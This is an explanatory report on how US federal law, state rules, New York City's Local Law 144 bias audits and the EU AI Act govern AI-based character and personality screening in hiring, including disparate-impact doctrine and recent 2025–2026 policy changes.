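No general law in the United States requires a hiring test to work. An employer can reject applicants using a character score that predicts nothing, and usually has to justify the score only after someone shows that it excludes a protected group more than others. An employer may therefore never have to justify a tool that misjudges every group equally.

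### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

A hiring practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better-paid departments. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

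Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
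3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Validity evidence matters mostly at the second step. Suppose a shop rejects applicants who score low for dependability, and far more men than women are rejected. The shop would have to show that the score is related to the job. Title VII doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", so lawyers have argued for decades about how much evidence is enough.

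Employers have less to prove in age cases, where they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, one person can challenge a test that screened them out because of a disability, without any statistics about a group. An applicant who stammers could therefore make an employer justify its video interview even if nobody had compared the scores of people who stammer with those of other applicants.

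### What counts as proof under the Uniform Guidelines

In 1978, the EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which give employers detailed advice on the second step. An employer can validate a test in three ways, each with its own list of "essential" items to document.

| Kind of validation | What the employer has to show | What this could mean for a dependability score | Essential items |
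|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict important parts of how people work | Low scorers later miss more shifts | 34 |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of the job | Unsuitable, because dependability is a trait and not a task | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | The score agrees with other measures of dependability, and dependable people do this job better | 25 |

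A content study suits a typing test for typists because the job is typing. But the guidelines don't let employers rely on content alone for tests that claim to measure traits, including personality and judgement, even if the questions resemble the job, as a question about an angry customer does for a call centre. The agencies' published answers to questions about the guidelines use dependability as an example. An employer can use content to justify checking an applicant's past attendance, which is observable behaviour, but not to justify a measure of dependability itself. A score for honesty inferred from an interview would face the same objection.

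HireVue's studies in five organisations are criterion-related evidence, but its agreement with expert raters isn't. The guidelines generally treat a test as related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, and all five of HireVue's correlations were. The guidelines set no minimum correlation, but the agencies look more closely at a weak one from a very large study if the test has a large disparate impact.

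The guidelines also don't accept a test's name, its publisher's reputation, testimonials or promotional literature in place of evidence. A promotional claim like "instant visibility into values alignment" would not count. An employer can use a study done elsewhere if the two jobs involve substantially the same work, so a small firm doesn't always need its own. But a result from a call centre would do little to justify using the same score to hire nurses.

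### Invalid tests that need no defence

These requirements apply only if a test has a disparate impact. The guidelines expressly do not require a validity study otherwise. The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that Pymetrics also applied to its models. The impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest pass rate, and the agencies generally treat a ratio below .80 as evidence of disparate impact.

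If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the ratio is

impact ratio = [1 − Φ(c + d)] / [1 − Φ(c)]

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point, c is the cut-off measured in standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average, and d is the gap between the two groups' averages. The table compares a useless test with one that has the .24 correlation HireVue reported and a gap of .20, the size of the difference between white and Black applicants in its maintenance study.

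| Test | Correlation with performance | Pass rates of the two groups | Impact ratio | Below four fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0 | 10% and 10% | 1.00 | No |
| Useful test, higher-scoring group passes half the time | .24 | 50% and 42% | .84 | No |
| The same test, higher-scoring group passes a tenth of the time | .24 | 10% and 7% | .69 | Yes |

The employer that picks people at random has nothing to prove, while the one with the better test may need a validation study. (The middle row isn't entirely safe either. Smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and with about 300 applicants in each group, 50% against 42% would reach statistical significance.)

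Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, describes the Civil Rights Act more generously in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She wrote that the question under the Act for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That question comes at the second step, which many claims never reach. A vendor that wants to protect its customers from lawsuits therefore has more reason to shrink the gap between groups than to improve its predictions.

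The Office of Legal Counsel makes nearly the opposite complaint. It points out that employers often can't tell whether a test has a disparate impact until they analyse the results by race and sex, and argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another. On this view, hardly any test qualifies for the exemption for tests without a disparate impact. That may be true for large employers that score thousands of people, but it is less true for a firm that hires six people a year, because the numbers are too small to show a pattern.

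### Guidance on AI tools and its removal

The EEOC explained how these rules apply to hiring software in two documents. The first, published in May 2022, covered disability. In it, the EEOC warned employers that vendors who claim to have removed bias usually mean bias based on race and sex, and may have done little about disability. Even a test that predicts performance well for most people can be wrong about someone whose condition affects how they take it. One example was a personality test that asks about optimism. Such questions don't necessarily make the test a medical examination, but if an applicant with major depression answers them negatively and is rejected as a result, the test may have screened that person out illegally.

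The second document, from May 2023, covered Title VII. It treated software that helps make hiring decisions as a selection procedure under the Uniform Guidelines, and its examples included scores for personality and "cultural fit". It said employers could be responsible for a tool's disparate impact even if a vendor built it, and advised them to ask the vendor what checks it had run. In April 2024 the EEOC joined other agencies in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), which said that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices.

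The EEOC took both technical documents off its website in January 2025, after President Trump returned to office. Neither had created new duties, so the law did not change, but employers lost the plainest official explanation of how it applied to AI.

In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set out to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC cut back its enforcement in response, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In September 2025 it gave field offices 15 days to close investigations based only on disparate impact. Seyfarth adds that the agency sent complainants letters allowing them to sue, and that it has eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and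 labour economists, who are essential to cases about AI in hiring.

One of those people sued the EEOC in October 2025 for closing her case. In November, a federal judge in Washington questioned whether he had the power to make the agency continue disparate impact investigations, as Foretek (2025) reported in *Judge Questions EEOC's Halt On Disparate Impact Probes*.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

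On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The EEOC had requested the opinion.

Its central argument is that employers who fear lawsuits over statistics will start making decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city. The office therefore wants disparate impact used only to detect likely intentional discrimination, and sets three limits on liability.

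**Job-relatedness.** A practice needs only to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that selection procedures, including aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores, are job-related. It doesn't mention personality tests, but its reasoning would seem to cover them. An employer could defend a conscientiousness score by pointing out that organised people plausibly make better workers, without having to show that the software can tell who is organised.

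Applicants must identify the specific hiring practice and show that it caused a disparity. They need plausible facts about this when they file the lawsuit, but few know what a tool scored or how other applicants did. Title VII lets a court treat a hiring process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements, which could help people whose interview, game results and answers went into a single score.

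The applicant must prove that an alternative practice would have less disparate impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's assessment should stand. Structured interviews scored by people seem to predict performance slightly better than HireVue's software, but an employer could reject them because they take thousands more hours.

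The office then applied these limits to the validation rules. It counted the essential items, called the level of detail overbearing, and quoted the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who finds the requirements "incomprehensible" to a typical employer. It concluded that an employer that meets these requirements has done far more than Title VII requires.

The complaint about paperwork is partly fair. If the true correlation is .24, an employer needs about 135 hires to have a good chance of detecting it, and many employers never hire that many people for one job. But small firms can already avoid much of this burden by borrowing studies done elsewhere. An agency could also shorten the list of documents and still require some evidence that a score predicts something. The opinion replaces that requirement with a presumption, which is especially lenient for character scores because a trait can matter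 for a job even when the software measures it badly.

The legal argument is weakest on *Griggs*, because the test the Supreme Court rejected in that case was an ordinary intelligence test, much like the aptitude tests the office presumes to be job-related. The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court said that good intentions would not make a test of this kind lawful. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it said it was restoring the ideas of job-relatedness and business necessity from *Griggs* and other early cases, and it required employers to prove both. The National Women's Law Center, in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), accuses the office of ignoring more than fifty years of settled law and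 making it easier to exclude capable workers.

The office also argues in the opinion that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This could create legal risk for vendors that try to reduce group differences, such as HireVue, which trains its models to keep gaps between groups small. A court that accepted the office's reasoning might treat that training as evidence against the company or its customers, although no court is known to have done so.

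The office did not address claims about age, so its reasoning doesn't directly affect the nationwide age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### The guidelines' present status

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. It did not repeal anything, and courts can ignore it, though Crowell & Moring expects employers to use its arguments when they are sued.

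In July 2026 the EEOC listed two planned changes to the Uniform Guidelines. The first would rescind the advice on how to validate a test. The second would end the duty to keep records on validation and on how each race and sex fares, and it requires the EEOC to invite public comment first. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) found no stated reason for handling the two differently. The published timetable scheduled the final decision on the validation advice for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), which cautions that such dates often slip.

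By October the EEOC had sent a proposed withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes. As far as is known, it had not published a final rule by early December, so the guidelines remain in place. Other agencies can act separately, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

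Completing the withdrawal would not change the three steps, because they are in the statute and only Congress can change them. It would affect the evidence at step two. An employer that follows the guidelines today has an officially approved way to show that its test is job-related. Without them, it would have to persuade a judge some other way, and the judge might still apply the old standards, which reflect decades of research on testing. The National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep their validation records. Former EEOC leaders have also called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* describes companies that are unsure whether to keep checking their tools for unintended bias.

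Applicants can still sue, but without the EEOC they have to find the evidence themselves. A single applicant can't demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins or spread the cost of a statistical analysis over thousands of applicants, as the agency could.

State officials can fill part of the gap. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It maintains that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, released it with a statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), accusing the administration of falsely calling civil rights protections illegal. Illinois signed the guidance, but Colorado did not. The guidance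 restates existing law, so it adds no duty to validate a test.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

Some states have recently strengthened disparate-impact claims under their own laws, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes. Three states have also written rules for AI in hiring, and their requirements differ a good deal.

| Rule | Starts | Main duty | Does it require a validity study? |
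|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Avoid discrimination through automated systems, and keep records for four years | Only to defend a disparate impact |
| Illinois video interview law | January 2020 | Explain the AI and get consent | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | Avoid AI with a discriminatory effect, and tell people about its use | No |
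| Colorado's replacement AI law | January 2027 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | No |

California's civil rights regulations address character screening most directly. Their examples of automated systems include questions and games that measure personality, attitude or "cultural fit", and software that analyses word choice, voice or facial expressions in online interviews. Under these rules, games and puzzles that are likely to reveal a disability can count as medical examinations. The ACLU makes a similar allegation about Criteria's Emotify test.

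California employers don't have to test their tools for bias, but if someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer did, how thorough and recent the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. The state also defines business necessity more strictly than the Office of Legal Counsel does. The practice must effectively serve an overriding business purpose, which is hard to show for a score that predicts nothing. Because California adopted the Uniform Guidelines in its own regulations, they would remain in force there even if the EEOC withdrew them.

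The Illinois video interview law applies when an employer uses AI to analyse applicants' recordings. Before the interview, the employer must explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates. An applicant might learn that the software scores dependability, but the employer doesn't have to say whether the score has predicted anything. If AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview, the employer must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state each year. These reports could show unequal selection rates, but not whether the scores are accurate.

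The newer Illinois provision bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, even if they don't intend it to. It doesn't explicitly include a business-necessity defence, so it is unclear how far good validity evidence would help an employer whose tool has a disparate impact.

Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty to examine these tools. Its 2024 AI Act would have made employers take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess each high-risk system, including the metrics they used to judge its performance. The legislature postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026 before those duties took effect. Under the new law, a rejected applicant can get an explanation, correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review. These rights work best for factual mistakes, since a personality label would be as hard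 to dispute as it is under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

A second set of California regulations, on privacy, comes closer to requiring that a tool work. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace or substantially replace human judgement in hiring must generally allow applicants to opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The requirement that the tool work applies even when every group passes at the same rate. The regulations don't specify what evidence is enough, and an employer avoids the opt-out rule if its recruiters genuinely make the decisions. But an employer that relied on the exception for a personality score would need to explain how it knew the score worked if the state's privacy regulator asked.

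## New York City's bias audits and what they leave out

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, requires the employers it covers to have a yearly bias audit, which calculates how a tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York became the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software when enforcement began in July 2023. The audit does not test whether a score measures character or predicts job performance.

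### Which tools count

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It covers such software only when an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for jobs or promotions.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives examples of results the rule covers, including scores for a person's fit with a job and labels that assign someone a trait. The rule applies only if a computer helped choose the inputs or their weights. It therefore covers a model that learned from raters' judgements, but probably not a traditional integrity test with a fixed scoring key written by psychologists.

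An employer "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement if it does any of three things:

1. It relies on the score alone.
2. It gives the score more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's opinion.

Suppose two employers buy the same personality software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the CV and interview 30% each, so it must have the software audited. The other gives all three equal weight, so it doesn't need an audit. An applicant could give both employers the same answers and get the same score, but have the law's protection at only one of them.

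Employers decide for themselves which side of this line they are on. Many recruiters look at a score alongside a CV and probably couldn't say which mattered more. The department's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explain that screening at any stage counts. An employer that automatically rejected everyone with a low score would need an audit, even if a recruiter then chose among the rest.

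The law covers only jobs based at least part time at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to one. It also covers only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion, so an employer could score strangers' LinkedIn profiles to decide whom to invite to apply without an audit.

### What employers have to do

An employer can't use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and the vendor can arrange the audit. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios.

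The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, and must tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but under the department's rule the employer doesn't have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They found the law unclear on whether the city could also count every applicant who should have received a notice, which could raise the total.

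### How the audit works

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate. When 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another advance, the first group's impact ratio is .30/.50, or .60.

Many character tools produce a number instead of a decision. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it:

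scoring rate = people in the group above the overall median / people in the group

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

The department illustrates this with an invented employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 8 | 62.5% | .97 |
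| Native American or Alaska Native | 16 | 62.5% | .97 |
| Black or African American | 32 | 50.0% | .78 |
| Two or more races | 20 | 50.0% | .78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | .65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | .58 |

Four of the seven groups are below .80, the usual warning level under federal guidelines. Local Law 144 would still let the employer keep using the score, because it requires no action regardless of the audit's results. Other discrimination laws also apply, so a rejected applicant could try to use the published figures in a disparate-impact claim.

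### Why random scores do well

If a vendor sold a "dependability" score that was really a random number, every applicant would have an even chance of scoring above the median, so each group's scoring rate would tend towards 50% and the impact ratio towards 1. This useless score would look better in an audit as the vendor scored more people, because chance differences between groups would shrink. The ratio would average about .90 with two groups of 100 people, about .97 with 1,000 in each group, and about .99 with 10,000.

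Chance can also make an unbiased tool look biased when groups are small. Auditors have to compare groups defined by both sex and race, and the culture-fit example has 14 of them. In that example, 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of .33. With groups this small, random scores would produce at least one ratio that low more than half the time.

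The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is a poor safeguard against small numbers, because it depends on a group's share of applicants and not on its size. The smallest groups in the example have four people each, but that is 2.4% of the total, so the auditor has to include them. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a precise result. (The summary must still give the omitted group's size and rate, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio.)

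### What else the audit can miss

The required calculations cover only sex and race or ethnicity, not disability or age. A test that screened out most autistic applicants or marked down everyone over 50 could get a perfect audit. The ACLU's complaints about personality tests are largely about disability, and the nationwide group claim against Workday is about age, so a bias audit would provide no evidence on either.

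Using the median can also hide a gap that matters in practice. If two equally large groups differed by .20 standard deviations, the gap in HireVue's maintenance study, the audit of a tool that only produces scores would report an impact ratio of about .85 at the median. If the employer interviewed only the top tenth, the ratio would be about .70.

Employers can pool their data for an audit, even if they use the tool for different kinds of jobs. If the employer with the .60 ratio pooled its data with another that selected 450 of 900 applicants from each group, the combined rates would be 48% and 50%, and the ratio would rise to .96. The first employer could rely on that audit because it contributed data to it.

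If there isn't enough data from real use, the auditor can use "test data". The department's only requirement for this data is an explanation of where it came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The audit also leaves out human screeners, who are usually the alternative to the AI. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, men had an impact ratio of about .65 on the AI's shortlist, and women had one of about .85 on the recruiters' shortlist. An employer that used the AI to pick its shortlist would have to publish the AI's impact ratios, but no employer has to publish its recruiters' ratios.

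### How many employers published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
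| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. These numbers look very low, but they don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published report might:

- use no such tool
- use one without knowing about the law
- have decided that its tool isn't covered
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it has chosen not to publish
- have put the report somewhere hard to find.

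An employer could also have sent its notices by email or post, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply for any jobs. Some of these explanations involve breaking the law and others don't, and an outsider can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops and warehouses, where applicants often take personality tests.

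The published results were almost all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below .80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, so the published results may not mean that the tools treat groups fairly evenly. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below .80 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

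Employers have good reason to hide a bad result. Publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to the tools employers use.

Applicants would struggle to use the reports anyway. The students often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and no report explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

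### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) give the review's main figures and agree on its main findings. DLA Piper is a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so both have a commercial reason to want employers to take the law seriously.

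The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how the companies published the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company could account for several. The sample included only companies that had at least tried to comply and left out employers that had published nothing, so the figures don't measure how common violations are across the city.

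The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

A few months before the review came out, the commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had received few complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and would continue an "education-first approach". The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying, because most test calls were misdirected. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they never learn that software scored them.

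The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, better records of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations in the review.

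### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. It names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

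In September the city won a record $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, the NYC Mayor's Office announced. That is the best-known result for workers so far, and it is unrelated to hiring software. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144 this year. In August its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no enforcement action, but the page mainly explains the rules and might not list fines.

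A more active department could find out what researchers can't. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department used one to get an employer's hiring records, it could check how much weight recruiters gave to a personality score, and so whether the employer was right to decide it needed no audit. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff concluded it could and rarely had.

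## What the EU AI Act bans, and what it will require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some kinds of character screening and will set conditions on nearly all the rest. These conditions will apply even if a tool treats every group alike, whereas US validation rules usually require an employer to justify a score only if it excludes one group more than others. They will also apply to vendors outside the EU if employers use their scores in the EU.

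The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Four are relevant to screening applicants: inferring emotions at work, deducing beliefs from biometric data, social scoring and predicting crimes. These bans have applied since February 2, 2025. Most other character screening will count as high-risk, the Act's term for systems in categories, such as recruitment, that carry special duties. Those duties start on December 2, 2027.

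### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Applicants don't work for the employer yet, so the ban's wording left some doubt about whether it covers hiring. In February 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, said in guidelines that don't bind the courts that the ban covers applicants too, because employers already have power over them during hiring.

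The Commission also limited the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. Faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm count, but the content of written text does not. An employer's software may therefore conclude that an applicant is angry from the words of an email, but not from the way the applicant typed it. A court could read the ban more broadly, because its wording doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission took that condition from a definition elsewhere in the Act to keep the rules consistent.

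The Commission's example concerns written text, but the ban probably doesn't cover a model that receives only the transcript of a spoken answer either, for the same reason. HireVue's model has worked this way since the company dropped facial analysis.

The ban's safety exception covers only life and health. The Commission specifically excludes protecting property against theft or fraud, so employers can't use theft prevention as a justification.

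The Act's preamble gives scientific reasons for the ban, including the limited reliability of emotion recognition and the way expressions vary between cultures. Much the same objections apply to personality scores taken from faces, but the Act does not separately ban those.

### Whether a trait counts as an emotion

On an ordinary reading of the Act, software that scores conscientiousness from a face isn't inferring an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions, which include happiness, anger, embarrassment and shame, are passing states, while a personality trait is a lasting tendency. The Commission doesn't mention personality traits in its guidance on this ban.

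Emotional stability is a harder case, because it describes how easily someone becomes anxious or upset. Software might detect anxiety in an applicant's voice and report it as a trait. The Commission warned companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and a regulator could say the same about calling it a trait. A vendor could reply that its model never identifies an emotion, much as the models in the Hickman study calculated trait scores directly from facial movements. No court is known to have decided the question.

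The ban may also cover some software that claims to judge integrity. The Commission reads the ban as covering "emotions or intentions", although Article 5 names only emotions. Under the Commission's reading, an employer can't use software that claims to detect from an applicant's face that they intend to deceive. A court that kept to the words of Article 5 might allow such software.

### Beliefs, social scores and predicted crimes

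Article 5 separately bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their religion or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, race, sexual orientation or sex life. One of the Commission's examples is a system that "claims to be capable of" deducing religion from faces or tattoos, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by showing that its product doesn't work.

This affects tools that claim to read values. A preference for teamwork is hardly a philosophical belief, but Schwartz's model of values includes tradition, which covers respect for religious customs. A vendor that used applicants' faces to score them on tradition would come close to deducing their religion. The ban doesn't cover conclusions drawn from social media activity, but companies that infer beliefs from posts must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main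 privacy law, which restricts the use of data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs, whatever the source.

The ban on social scoring covers scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personality characteristics, if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context. Rejecting someone for a warehouse job over years of private posts about their family life might fall under the ban. The Commission doesn't seem to think the ban rules out social media checks altogether, since it uses them as an example of a high-risk system.

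The fourth ban covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a criminal offence, such as theft, based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. It probably doesn't apply to a shop using an integrity test to protect its own stock, though this is also untested. The wording seems to fit such a test, but in the Commission's view the ban covers only some private companies, mainly those acting for the authorities or under a legal duty.

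### One applicant, three inputs

Suppose Ana applies for a job in a shop and describes a mistake she once made. One tool analyses her face on video, another the tone of her recorded voice, and a third her typed answer. The two bans on biometric inferences treat the video and the voice recording alike.

| What the software concludes | From her face or tone of voice | From her typed words |
|---|---|---|
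| She was anxious while answering | Banned | Allowed, high-risk |
| She intends to deceive the employer | Banned, on the Commission's reading | Allowed, high-risk |
| She is low in emotional stability | Unsettled | Allowed, high-risk |
| She is conscientious | Probably allowed, high-risk | Allowed, high-risk |
| She is religious | Banned | Outside the ban, but the GDPR restricts it |

Each tool's column depends on the data the software analyses, not on how Ana gave her answer. If the second vendor transcribed the recording and scored only the words, its tool would probably move to the right-hand column. If the third vendor also measured how fast and how hesitantly she typed, its tool would move to the left-hand column. Individual countries can also have stricter rules that protect workers.

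The table doesn't show which tool is most accurate. A conscientiousness score based on Ana's typed words could be just as wrong as one based on her face.

### Why character scores will be high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on recruitment covers AI intended for choosing whom to hire, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. On May 19, 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Commission published draft guidelines explaining the entry. As far as is known, it had not adopted a final version by early December.

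In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission treats two example hiring tools as high-risk. One, which closely resembles an AVI, scores applicants' written or spoken answers, then ranks them to decide who gets an interview. The other searches social networks and other records and labels applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk".

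The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory ones. Scheduling interviews would qualify. But a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the legal definition lists performance at work, reliability and behaviour among them. An AI tool that scores an applicant's character is therefore profiling that applicant.

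The classification also stays the same if a recruiter has the final say. It wouldn't change if an employer gave the score a little less weight either, although doing so can spare a New York employer a bias audit. A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into separate programs for transcribing, scoring and summarising, because the Commission would assess them together. The draft also covers software that searches online for possible candidates, so people can be protected before they apply.

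The Act will not cover most older integrity tests. A test is probably not an AI system if psychologists wrote a fixed scoring key and a computer only adds up the answers.

### The duties on vendors and employers

| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires | What this could mean for a dependability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Vendor | Relevant, representative data, and checks for bias | Include applicants like those the employer will score |
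| Documentation | Vendor | A record of the design, tests and accuracy, overall and for particular groups | Report separately on people who stammer, if they are among the intended applicants |
| Accuracy | Vendor | An "appropriate" level, stated in the instructions | Tell employers how well the score performs, and by what measure |
| Human oversight | Vendor and employer | A competent person who can understand and override the output | Train recruiters not to trust the score automatically |
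| Information | Employer | Tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them | Tell applicants before or while scoring them |
| Explanation | Employer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that seriously affects someone | Tell a rejected applicant that low dependability counted against them |

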